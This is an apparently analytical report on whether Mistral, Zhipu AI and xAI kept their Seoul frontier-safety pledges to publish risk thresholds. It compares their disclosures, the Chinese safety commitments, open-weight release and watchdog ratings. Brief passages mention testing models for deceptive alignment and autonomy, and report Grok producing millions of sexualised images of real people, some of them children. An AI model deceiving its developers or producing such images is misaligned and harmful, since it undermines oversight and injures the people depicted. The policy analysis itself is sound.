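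That division of labour is sensible for everyday harms. A bank that builds a customer assistant knows its customers and legal duties better than Mistral does, and can choose filters to match. It doesn't work for deliberate misuse, where the person running the model wants the safeguards gone. Mistral's card assigns responsibility for what happens after release but doesn't explain how Mistral judged the remaining risk beforehand, a judgement that commitment IV leaves to the developer.

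On its page *Child abuse prevention*, Mistral promises to build preventive principles into how it develops, deploys and maintains its generative AI. So the company is willing to publish safety promises that cover a model's whole life, but it has not done the same for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Stanford University's transparency index of December 2025 gives developers a point for each item they make public. In the index's *Mistral Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), Mistral scores zero on all of the first 26 indicators for its model Mistral Medium 3. These cover where the training data came from, how the company processed it, and how much computing power and energy the model took. The report quotes Mistral's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

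None of those indicators covers risk thresholds, but two matter for open release. One is data processing, because outsiders cannot tell from Mistral's disclosures whether it filters dangerous material out of its training data. The other is computing power, which EU law uses as a rough sign that a model may pose systemic risk and therefore needs closer control.

Commitment VII's exception for commercial secrets could reasonably cover the datasets and training methods that Mistral describes as proprietary. The exception seems less applicable to a limit on how much help Mistral's models may give with a weapon, since a competitor would have little obvious use for that information.

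Mistral has passed up other chances to describe its practices. Since February 2025, developers have been able to report on their risk assessment, security and incident handling through the G7's Hiroshima process questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed substantive reports. Mistral, although based in a G7 country, did not file one, and neither did xAI or Meta. The Future of Life Institute also found no commitment from Mistral to notify governments of serious incidents and no published reports on misuse of its models.

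### Mistral and the EU code

Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. No framework that it may have written under the code is public.

The code's Safety and Security chapter would require much of what Mistral promised in Seoul. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes duties to identify, assess, mitigate and report risks throughout a model's life, and to assess them before the model reaches the market. These duties apply only to developers whose models pose systemic risk as the AI Act defines it. xAI's framework of June 2026 follows the same chapter and gives some idea of what a Mistral version might look like.

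Under the code, a developer gives its framework to the European Commission's AI Office and has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral may therefore have given regulators a framework that the public has not seen. This might be enough for Mistral's customers, since a regulator with real powers can check more than someone reading a website can. But Mistral would still not have kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

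### Arthur Mensch on severe risk

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said repeatedly that he doesn't take the most extreme warnings about AI seriously. The Future of Life Institute collected his statements. In a 2024 interview with the investor Elad Gil, he called the discussion of existential risk, including the idea that language models could help to produce biological weapons, "ill defined" and said it "has little scientific evidence". The same year he dismissed talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) as "about creating God". In February 2026 he told *Le Monde* that warnings of extreme risk were often "distraction tactics".

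Mensch also believes that some large companies exaggerate existential risk to win regulations that would shut out smaller rivals. This worry has some basis, particularly for developers of open models. A law requiring every developer to filter requests and monitor users would suit companies that only host their models, but it would in effect forbid publishing weights.

The Seoul pledge was much less demanding, though, because each company chooses its own thresholds. Mistral could have set thresholds that its models were nowhere near reaching and explained why it thought they were far off. Such a framework might be only a few pages long, but outsiders could compare it with later test results.

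New evidence has also appeared since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 finding on Grok 4 and weapons makes it harder to claim that there is "little scientific evidence" without publishing one's own tests. The finding doesn't settle how large the danger is, and it doesn't directly concern Mistral's models.

Mensch thinks the biggest danger in the near future is AI's massive influence on how people think and vote. Mistral could write thresholds around persuasion. The subject is not too vague for a framework, since xAI added harmful manipulation to its own in June 2026. But Mistral has published no threshold for this risk either.

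### What Zhipu signed in China

In December 2024, two months before the Paris deadline, Zhipu joined a second safety pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), hereafter the Chinese commitments. The seventeen first signatories also included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, and two of the later Seoul signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax.

The text has six commitments. Each company promises to:

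- appoint a leader and a team for AI safety and manage risk throughout development and deployment
- test models before releasing or updating them, including by red-teaming (having experts attack the model to find its faults)
- protect training data and users' data
- secure the software and hardware that its systems run on
- tell the public about its safety measures and its models' abilities, limits and risks
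- do research on the safety of newer applications, such as AI agents and robots

The signatories also accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but they set no deadline and don't promise a document with specified contents.

Comparisons of the Chinese commitments with the Seoul ones have mostly stressed their similarities. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring those made in Seoul. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, some in identical language, and thought that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one.

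The similarity ends at the Seoul pledge's most demanding requirements. Singer points out that Seoul is fundamentally about setting red lines and deciding what to do when a model reaches them, and the Chinese text has no equivalent. It asks companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", and the Chinese wording could equally mean limits on danger or minimum standards of good practice. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, which widens the range of things a "safety baseline" might cover. The text gives no examples of an intolerable risk and has no halt clause like the one in Seoul's commitment IV.

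The testing commitment also has a different emphasis. For large models, it prioritizes understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could fulfill it completely, including testing whether its model gives sound medical advice, without ever checking whether the model could help someone cause harm with a pathogen.

On open release, however, the Chinese commitments go further than the Seoul text, which doesn't address the subject. Signatories agree to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". Singer connects this line to China's strength in open models. It is only half a sentence, and the signatories don't define "appropriate", so a company could satisfy it by publishing a filter alongside the weights. But it establishes that publishing a model calls for safety measures of its own, which xAI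 doesn't say as directly in any version of its framework.

In July 2025, CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions working on AI safety, launched a revised text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its open-source line is plainer in Chinese than in English: companies are to take corresponding safety measures when they open-source. The revision adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a provision for companies to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and high-risk scenarios. This brings it closer to the Seoul pledge's focus on severe risks, though it names no such risks and still sets no thresholds. It also drops a phrase from the 2024 text about "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents.

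The Chinese commitments may have more influence in China than their wording suggests. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the industry alliance, and the think tank that led the effort, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to the same ministry. According to Singer, the alliance's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The open-source commitment could become a regulation in the same way.

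The academy also planned to follow up the 2025 text through company disclosures and testing. A reader commented on AI Frontiers that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed that July how they carried out the first commitments, but did not mention Zhipu. If Zhipu did file a disclosure, it would be the closest thing to a public account of the company's safety practices, but it would not need to contain a threshold to show how Zhipu met the Chinese commitments.

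### Zhipu's survey answers

Zhipu has told the Future of Life Institute more about its internal practices than Mistral has disclosed publicly. Zhipu's answers are unaudited, and most are multiple-choice.

One of Zhipu's answers to the survey implies that it has a threshold it hasn't published. In both 2025 and 2026, Zhipu said it has a formal written policy of notifying outside authorities, in its case a regulator, if testing shows that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The survey defines this threshold as a level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own safety framework. OpenAI said both times that it had no such policy. A policy like this needs a threshold to trigger it, so either Zhipu has one internally or it picked the option closest to its duties under Chinese law.

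The second explanation is plausible. China's rules on generative AI services, in force since 2023, already require providers to remove unlawful content, correct the model and report to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute cites this duty as its evidence on incident reporting at Zhipu, but notes that the rules are not directly tied to catastrophic events.

Zhipu also reported in 2025 that in an emergency it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours, and that it had tested this within the previous year. It said it could also tighten safeguards or restrict particular capabilities, and that it had an emergency plan with a named commander and round-the-clock cover. In 2026 it added that it had run a full live drill. These are serious preparations for a hosted service, but they don't help with weights that Zhipu has already published.

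Much of the work of Zhipu's safety staff also protects only the hosted service. Zhipu treated the size and duties of its safety teams as confidential in 2025, but in 2026 it described a Safety Center with more than ten technical employees, who work on jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and an "online safety controller".

The most important survey answer for open release is the one on task-specific fine-tuning, in which a developer retrains its own model to be good at something dangerous and then measures how good it has become. Anyone who downloads the weights could do the same retraining. OpenAI said in its 2026 answers that it had run such tests in biology and cybersecurity on gpt-oss, whose weights it published, but not on GPT-5.5, which it only hosts.

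In 2025 Zhipu reported that before releasing its flagship model, it had tested the model by retraining it for tasks in at least three high-risk areas. It listed biology, chemistry, cyber-offence, persuasion and politics. In 2026 it reported only partial testing and ticked one category, deceptive alignment and autonomy, meaning a model that hides its aims or acts on its own. If both answers are accurate, Zhipu stopped retraining its flagship for weapons-related tasks as its models were becoming more capable. But the answers may differ because different people read the question differently. Neither answer includes results, so outsiders can't tell what the 2025 tests found.

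The narrower testing is hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper on open-weight risk that Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI, which recommends testing open models after hostile retraining. If Zhipu had adopted this advice as company policy and attached a threshold to it, it would have had a framework better suited to open release than anything xAI has published. But the paper addresses developers in general and offers no thresholds specific to open models.

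### The unpublished plan for advanced AI

The survey also asks whether a company has a plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. Zhipu answered in 2025 that it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models had "not yet reached the level of AGI". That December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) counted it as progress that Zhipu "has indicated that it is developing an existential-risk plan". In 2026 Zhipu again reported an internal plan and withheld it, this time saying that the field was developing rapidly and "many uncertainties" surrounded the solutions.

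The first reason would at least have stopped applying once the models improved, while the second could apply for as long as anyone does AI research. Neither fits well with the idea behind the Seoul commitments that a company should set its limits before a model reaches them.

Zhipu's leaders take extreme risks more seriously than Mensch does. In October 2025 Zhang Peng, the chief executive, signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The heads of the other eight companies in the 2026 index did not sign. The letter is the closest thing to a red line that anyone at Zhipu has publicly endorsed. But superintelligence is far beyond current models, and Zhang's signature doesn't commit the company to anything about its next release.

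### Tang Jie's case for openness

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, wrote in an internal memo in July 2026 that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible and that a select few should not control it. He argued that real safety comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) summarizes the memo's main points, drawing on a Bloomberg report.

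Open release benefits outside research and cyber defence, which supports this view. A parallel exists in software security, where many experts prefer code that anyone can inspect to code that depends on secrecy.

The parallel with open-source software fails once someone finds a fault. The maintainers of an open-source program publish a fix, and users have good reason to install it because the fault endangers them. When a model's fault is that it helps people build weapons, the users who want that help will want to keep the old version. Wide oversight can reveal the problem, but the developer can't recall the weights. Tang's argument therefore supports giving outsiders access to a model before its weights are published at least as well as it supports publishing them. Popa doesn't report Tang naming any capability that would be too dangerous to release.

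Zhipu also has business reasons for openness. Webster notes that open releases bring Chinese start-ups attention from investors and talented staff. He adds that limited access to advanced chips makes it hard for them to serve many users while training the next model. Such a company gains from letting other people run its models on their own hardware. Tang's company would probably favour open release even if the safety argument were weaker, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

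Zhipu's practice soon became more cautious than the memo. In August 2026 it announced it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company evidently thinks some abilities justify a delay, but it has published no rule for when to delay a release.

The Chinese government may set the firmest limit on Zhipu's releases. Popa notes that Tang's memo came shortly after Reuters reported that officials were considering restrictions on overseas access to the country's most advanced open models. Webster argues that Beijing could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, and infers that it did not consider the release of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 an unacceptable risk. He thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Under the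 Seoul text, companies are expected to take advice from their home governments where appropriate, so Zhipu can properly look to Beijing. But neither Zhipu nor the government has told the public what threshold, if any, officials have in mind.

### The documents against the Seoul requirements

The table sets this material beside the main requirements for a Seoul framework. "None found" means that no such provision has come to light.

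| Document | Thresholds | Mitigations | Procedure when a threshold is reached | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | required | required | required, including a halt if risk stays too high | not mentioned |
| Mistral's usage policy and Medium 3.5 model card | none found | banned uses; deployers add their own safeguards | none found | deployers mainly responsible for safety |
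| Any framework Mistral has under the EU code | not public | not public | not public | not public |
| Chinese commitments, 2024 and 2025 (Zhipu signed the 2024 text) | "risk baselines", with no levels | testing, data protection, secure infrastructure | none | "appropriate" measures, undefined |
| Zhipu's survey answers, 2025 and 2026 | implied but not stated | classifiers, jailbreak prevention, emergency rollback | notify a regulator | no rule given |
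| Tang Jie's memo, 2026 | none reported | participation, sharing, oversight | none reported | in favour |

Both companies have some mitigations, but neither has publicly stated how much risk is too much. Without that statement, the other requirements have little to apply to, because a company can't follow a procedure for what to do at a threshold it hasn't set.

### How the companies explain the gap

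No public explanation from Mistral for its lack of a framework has come to light. Mensch's interviews suggest one, since a chief executive who regards extreme risk as a distraction is unlikely to put much effort into a document about it. This is an inference, and it doesn't explain why the company signed the pledge. Mistral may also have decided that its work on the EU code makes a separate Seoul framework unnecessary.

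Zhipu has explained why it withholds its plan for AGI, but not why it has no framework. The "(yet)" in its 2026 answer comes from the survey's wording, so it isn't a promise to publish one. Singer's explanation for the lack of red lines in the Chinese commitments suggests a possible reason. According to Singer, the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after several years of tight control over technology companies, and red lines could have looked too restrictive. This would help to explain why METR's December 2025 list also showed no framework for 01.AI and MiniMax, the other two Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments. It can't be the full explanation, because the list showed none for the American company Inflection AI or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi either.

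Zhipu's point about uncertainty is fair, since nobody knows exactly where the limits for an open model should lie. But xAI published a draft with placeholder thresholds in February 2025 despite the same uncertainty.

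## How trackers rated the three companies at the Paris deadline

Mistral, Zhipu and xAI all rated poorly in the months around the Paris summit. Mistral and Zhipu had published no framework when the deadline passed. xAI had published a draft, which METR listed among the published frameworks, but the Midas Project counted xAI among the companies that had not fully kept the pledge.

### Grades from before the deadline

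SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, released its first ratings of AI companies on 2 October 2024. Most of its money comes from the charity Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. According to Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, its researchers assessed how each company red-teamed its models, identified risks and planned to reduce them. The researchers did not red-team any models themselves.

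SaferAI gave six companies, not including Zhipu, scores out of five for their risk management. xAI came last with zero. SaferAI rated Mistral and Meta "very weak" and OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak". Anthropic had the highest score, 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate".

SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow that xAI got the lowest possible score because it had barely published anything about risk management. He hoped xAI would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could raise the grade, and its draft framework appeared about four months later. Under this method, a company that kept good practices to itself would score no better than one that had none. That is a reasonable test of a promise to publish, but it gives little information about how dangerous Grok was at the time.

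On 11 December 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) graded six companies, including Zhipu and xAI but not Mistral, which joined the index in a later edition. Institute staff collected evidence on 42 indicators in six domains and sent the companies an 85-question survey. Seven outside reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave the grades. At least four reviewers graded each domain, and the institute averaged their marks on the American scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

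| Domain | Zhipu AI | xAI | Anthropic (highest overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ (1.55) | F (0) | C+ (2.67) |
| Current harms | D+ (1.50) | D (1.00) | B- (2.83) |
| Safety frameworks | F (0.35) | F (0.35) | D+ (1.67) |
| Existential safety strategy | F (0) | F (0.35) | D+ (1.57) |
| Governance and accountability | D (1.18) | F (0.57) | C+ (2.42) |
| Transparency and communication | C (2.17) | C (2.23) | D+ (1.63) |
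| Overall | D (1.11) | D- (0.75) | C (2.13) |

The safety frameworks domain is the closest to the Seoul pledge. Its indicators include risk thresholds, mitigations and the conditions under which a company would pause. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks by then, so the reviewers had nothing to assess for Zhipu, xAI or Meta, and all three averaged 0.35. Zhipu and xAI got Fs for this, but neither had broken its promise, because the Seoul deadline was still two months away. Anthropic's framework got the highest grade, a D+, and the reviewers thought that none of the three published frameworks set out clearly enough when the company would pause.

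xAI owed about half of its overall score to the transparency domain. Without it, the company would have averaged about 0.45, an F. The reviewers praised xAI for supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed. xAI and Zhipu were also the only companies that engaged with the survey's specific questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly pointed the institute to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. The institute took one grade step off in this domain for companies that did not engage. Good marks for answering questions and backing a law are reasonable in a general index, but they have no bearing on whether xAI had set a limit for its models.

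The evidence behind the risk assessment grades is more useful for judging open release. Zhipu had tested its GLM-4 model for cyber-offence and persuasion, but not for biological risks or the ability to act autonomously. xAI told the institute that it had worked with the companies Surge and Scale on pre-deployment tests for dangerous capabilities, but it had published no results, and the evidence sheet recorded no such tests for Grok 2. Neither company had tested a version of its model without safeguards, as a test for open release would require. Zhipu said in its survey answer that it removed potentially harmful material from its training data, but there was no other evidence for this.

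The Future of Life Institute considered giving xAI and Zhipu a small bonus because their models were weaker than the leaders' and probably posed less risk, but it dropped the idea for simplicity. The Seoul pledge covers only frontier models, which could justify similar leniency in the risk assessment domain, but hardly in the frameworks domain.

xAI's low marks from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute are not fully independent evidence. The institute drew on SaferAI's ratings when it designed its index, and its evidence sheet cites Chow's article about those ratings for the statement that xAI had published no risk assessments. Bengio had also publicly endorsed SaferAI's ratings before he sat on the institute's panel. But nobody has pointed to a risk assessment that both bodies missed.

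### METR's list of frameworks

METR helped to invent the kind of document that the Seoul signatories promised, proposing the idea in 2023 before any company had published one. Shortly after the deadline, it listed the companies that had published a framework, without grading the frameworks. METR warned that including a document "should not be considered an endorsement" of its contents and said it hoped the list would make comparison and criticism easier.

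Ten of the sixteen original signatories had a framework on the list, and xAI's entry was marked as a draft. Mistral and Zhipu were listed among the companies that had published nothing, along with Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. METR described IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

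METR did make some judgement about content, because it had to decide what counted as a framework. It accepted xAI's draft but not IBM's summary, apparently because xAI wrote about severe risks and how it might limit them, even though it had not settled the limits.

### The Midas Project's tracker

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later recorded xAI's missed May 2025 deadline, made the most direct check on the pledge. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker assesses whether each of the sixteen original signatories had published everything it promised by 10 February 2025, and gives letter grades for the quality of the policies.

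The Midas Project (2025) announced on 19 February that ten of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, xAI and Meta, had failed to publicly fulfil at least one component of the pledge. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project found all the companies' risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously or deceive their developers.

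The announcement doesn't give letter grades for Mistral, Zhipu or xAI, but other figures narrow the possibilities. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, summarises the tracker as showing that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. These numbers closely fit METR's list, in which ten original signatories had a framework that METR recognised and six, including Mistral and Zhipu, did not. If the six Fs went to the six companies without a framework, Mistral and Zhipu each got an F. xAI would then be one of the four that partly complied, with a grade between an F and a B-.

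This is an inference from totals, and it could be wrong about IBM or Samsung, which had published something. It is safer for Mistral and Zhipu, because neither had produced a document for the Midas Project to grade, and it is hard to see how either could have passed.

The tracker's author asked readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them one opinionated view of the policies as written and, where there was evidence, of how well the companies had carried them out. He invited corrections and planned to keep the tracker up to date. His warning matters most for fine distinctions, such as between a C and a D. Whether Mistral had published a framework is a matter of fact, and METR separately reached the same answer.

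He was disappointed. Many people had hoped that companies would compete to have the best safety policy, or that lawmakers could learn from their different approaches. He saw little urgency, and he thought the policies all claimed to control risk and differed mostly in how vague they were.

| Tracker and date | What it judged | Mistral | Zhipu AI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | risk management | "very weak" | not rated | 0 out of 5 |
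| Future of Life Institute, December 2024 | safety practices in general | not rated | D overall, F on frameworks | D- overall, F on frameworks |
| METR, after the deadline | whether a framework existed | none published | none published | draft published |
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | whether the company kept the whole promise | did not; probably an F | no framework to grade; probably an F | did not; no letter grade in the announcement |

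### Whether xAI's draft kept the promise

METR and the Midas Project were answering different questions about xAI, so both results can be right. The underlying dispute is whether the example values in xAI's draft count as thresholds. If they do, xAI had met at least part of commitment II; otherwise, the draft had no thresholds.

METR counted them. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks then available and looked for nine elements in each. xAI's draft had five of them:

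- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployed models
- a schedule for evaluations
- a plan for updating the policy

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft had all nine. Naver also had five, and Cohere and Nvidia had three each.

METR defined capability thresholds loosely, as descriptions of the levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require stronger safeguards. The passage it quoted from xAI's draft refers to thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. A company can meet METR's definition by describing a possible limit without adopting it.

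Gallagher was more critical of the draft, writing in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article based on the Midas Project's tracking, that it "largely consisted of placeholders". She treated the August 2025 framework as the more complete version and called it six months late. AI Lab Watch's assessment was in between. It described the draft as "not implemented" but credited it with thresholds.

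xAI arguably deserves credit for giving figures for named tests that other people could run, while most companies described dangerous abilities only in words. METR noted that only xAI and Magic relied so heavily on numerical benchmarks. A precise example can be more informative than a vague rule because readers can see roughly where the company thinks danger begins and dispute that judgment.

But nobody could check a model against the draft, although commitment II requires such a check. If a new Grok model had scored 20% on the virology test, where the example limit was 15%, xAI could have correctly replied that 15% was only an illustration. Example values are useful as a proposal, but they do not meet this part of the pledge.

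The overall result is the same whether or not one accepts the example values, because METR found that xAI's draft had none of the conditions for halting deployment or development that Commitment IV requires. xAI left out a central part of what it had promised, so the Midas Project was right to count it among the ten. xAI still did more by the deadline than Mistral or Zhipu. It gave critics a draft to examine, and much of the later criticism of the company depends on comparing its newer frameworks with that draft.

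### Open release in the ratings

None of the four trackers is known to have had a criterion for when a company may publish a model's weights. The Future of Life Institute came closest. Its reviewers criticised Meta for publishing the weights of its most advanced models, saying that people with bad intentions can easily remove the safeguards and that open release had already enabled misuse and weakened Meta's accountability.

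The same index also counted openness in Meta's favour. Its evidence sheet listed the downloadable weights as a form of access for outside researchers, and reviewers thought Meta's approach might reduce the risk of power becoming concentrated. Both points are reasonable, but the institute had no indicator that combined them, so each reviewer had to decide how much weight to give them. The published summary of the panel's reasons contains no comparable criticism of Zhipu or xAI.

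Meta had run trials in which people planned a chemical or biological attack with or without its Llama model, and experts compared the plans. According to the evidence sheet, Meta's account did not mention removing the model's safeguards first, which would be "critical for an open weights model". That remark could have become a criterion for every company that publishes weights, including Zhipu and xAI. The index listed "fine-tuning protections" among its 42 indicators, but no indicator covered a company's rules for deciding whether to publish weights.

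METR's nine elements include the security of model weights, which means preventing people from getting them without permission. METR counted this element as present in xAI's draft. The element does not address publication, so a company could satisfy it and then publish the weights. Neither the criteria that Chow reports for SaferAI nor The Midas Project's announcement addresses publication.

This gap was hard to avoid for trackers that measured companies against the Seoul text, because the text mentions weights only in connection with theft and leaks. As a result, a company that lets people download its models could earn the same marks for its framework as one that only hosts them. This made no difference for Mistral and Zhipu in February 2025, because neither had a framework to mark. For xAI, it meant that no tracker deducted points for leaving open whether the example limits applied to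 downloadable models.

### What the Paris summit did about the pledge

The Paris summit was the deadline for the pledge, but the governments there did not publish an assessment of which companies had met it. The summit's closing declaration noted the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits but did not list the companies that had kept them. France and China, the home countries of Mistral and Zhipu, signed the declaration. The United States, home of xAI, did not sign, nor did the United Kingdom, which had launched the pledge with South Korea nine months earlier.

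Governments paid more attention to adding signatories. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the Chinese commitments could help developers worldwide converge on safety practices in Paris. The British government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI as signatories just before the summit. METR's list soon included published frameworks from Nvidia and Magic, but it showed none for MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral or Zhipu.

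There was no official verdict on whether companies had kept their pledges, so nonprofit trackers became the main public record. ITU's governance report later that year used figures from the Midas Project's tracker to describe the outcome.

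## How the ratings changed from mid-2025 to 2026

After the Paris deadline, the Future of Life Institute published three more editions of its AI Safety Index, in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Over that year xAI's overall score fell by almost half, to 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Zhipu's score rose from 0.62 to 1.12 and then fell to 0.88, which put it ahead of xAI although it had still published no safety framework. Mistral entered the index in July 2026 and came last of nine companies.

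| Edition | xAI overall | xAI frameworks | Zhipu overall | Zhipu frameworks | Mistral overall | Mistral frameworks | Anthropic overall (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1.23 (D) | D+ | 0.62 (F) | F | not rated | not rated | 2.64 (C+) |
| December 2025 | 1.17 (D) | D+ | 1.12 (D) | D- | not rated | not rated | 2.67 (C+) |
| July 2026 | 0.65 (F) | D | 0.88 (D-) | D- | 0.33 (F) | F | 2.66 (C+) |

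### How the panel arrives at a grade

The method has changed little since 2024. The institute's staff gather evidence up to a cut-off date and survey the companies, and outside reviewers grade the companies. Each reviewer gives one letter grade for each domain that suits their expertise and decides how much each indicator counts. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
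|---|---|---|---|
| Companies graded | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Evidence up to | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Surveys from the three companies | xAI, Zhipu | xAI, Zhipu | Zhipu |

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so a change of one full letter in one domain moves the score by about 0.17. xAI's score fell by 0.52 between December 2025 and July 2026, equivalent to a total drop of about three full letters across the six domains.

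xAI avoided some criticism because of the panels' cut-off dates. The July 2025 panel finished scoring just before xAI released Grok 4 without publishing safety results, and the December panel did not consider Grok 4.1. The July 2026 panel graded too early to see the xAI framework that took effect on 30 June.

### xAI's fall

| Domain | xAI, July 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | Zhipu, July 2025 | Zhipu, July 2026 | Mistral, July 2026 |
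|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Current harms | D+ | F | D | C- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | F | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | C- | F | D+ | F | F |
| Information sharing | C+ | D | D | D | D- |

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised xAI to bring its draft framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's and to publish the safety tests it had run. xAI partly followed both recommendations. It replaced the draft in August, and its later model cards reported test results, which probably explains why risk assessment is the only domain where its letter grade improved.

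xAI lost more elsewhere. In July 2026 reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no sign that the company was engaging with existential risk. They called it "largely silent on most policy questions" apart from Musk's personal support for California's SB 1047. xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began. The institute's web summary of the July 2026 edition has a space for each company's progress, and for xAI and Mistral it says there is none to report.

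Part of the fall in xAI's governance grade may come from a change in the index. In July 2025 the governance domain included lobbying on safety laws, where Musk's support for SB 1047 could help xAI. From December the institute counted policy engagement under information sharing instead. Governance then covered company structure and whistleblower protection, where xAI had little in its favor. But xAI's information-sharing grade also fell, so moving the indicator can't explain the whole decline.

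### Why Zhipu finished ahead of xAI

xAI had the better letter in two domains in July 2026, risk assessment and safety frameworks. Zhipu had the better letter only in current harms, but there it got a C- and xAI an F. On the grading scale a C- is worth 1.7, and this difference outweighed xAI's two smaller leads.

The current harms rating covers how models behave in tests and what they have done in public use. The test results give little support for such a wide gap. On TrustLLM, a collection of tests for truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 0.58 out of 1 and xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.57. On six tests run by the Center for AI Safety, where lower is better, Grok 4.3 averaged 47.1 and GLM-5.1 averaged 54.5.

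The clearest difference between the companies was their record of incidents. In January 2026 people used Grok on Musk's social network X to digitally undress real people in photographs. The institute cites a Bloomberg count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day, and researchers' estimate that Grok made three million such images in under two weeks, some 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first said it would hold users responsible. Eleven days later it announced technical limits on the Grok account on X, but investigators found that the separate Grok app still made the images. Three teenagers sued in March.

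The incident recorded for Zhipu was much less serious. A Chinese government cybersecurity centre had named its Qingyan chatbot for collecting more personal information than users had agreed to.

The images came from a service that xAI hosted itself, where it could filter requests and withdraw features. The panel had good reason to mark xAI down for using that control so poorly. But the images did not involve model weights or the severe risks in the Seoul commitments, so Zhipu's lead doesn't mean that it had done more than xAI to keep its Seoul promise.

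### What the panel credited to Chinese regulation

The institute changed how it treated Chinese companies over the three editions. In July 2025 it gave Zhipu an F but cautioned that the index rewards self-governance and voluntary disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI, so companies there rely less on their own rules. By December the institute was explaining Chinese law to the reviewers in its grading sheets, and they commended several practices that the law requires. The reviewers pointed to binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, and to voluntary national standards for managing risk.

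Zhipu's rating rose to 1.12 partly because of regulation. The institute also credited the company with letting outside evaluators publish their safety results uncensored and with being willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency.

Chinese law requires providers of generative AI to file details of their algorithms with the authorities, assess security before deployment, label what their models produce and train them to refuse certain requests. Penalties run up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service. Labelling directly helped Zhipu in the current harms domain. The institute recorded that the law obliges Zhipu to mark AI-generated text and images, and found no such marking at xAI or Mistral.

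These duties cover much of what an ordinary user might encounter, but little of what the Seoul commitments address. According to the same edition, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or specifies how to assess them. Shanghai and Shenzhen have rules for high-risk AI, but these don't apply to Zhipu, which is in Beijing.

In July 2026 the panel was less generous with this credit. The institute wrote that Zhipu's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership", and it described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

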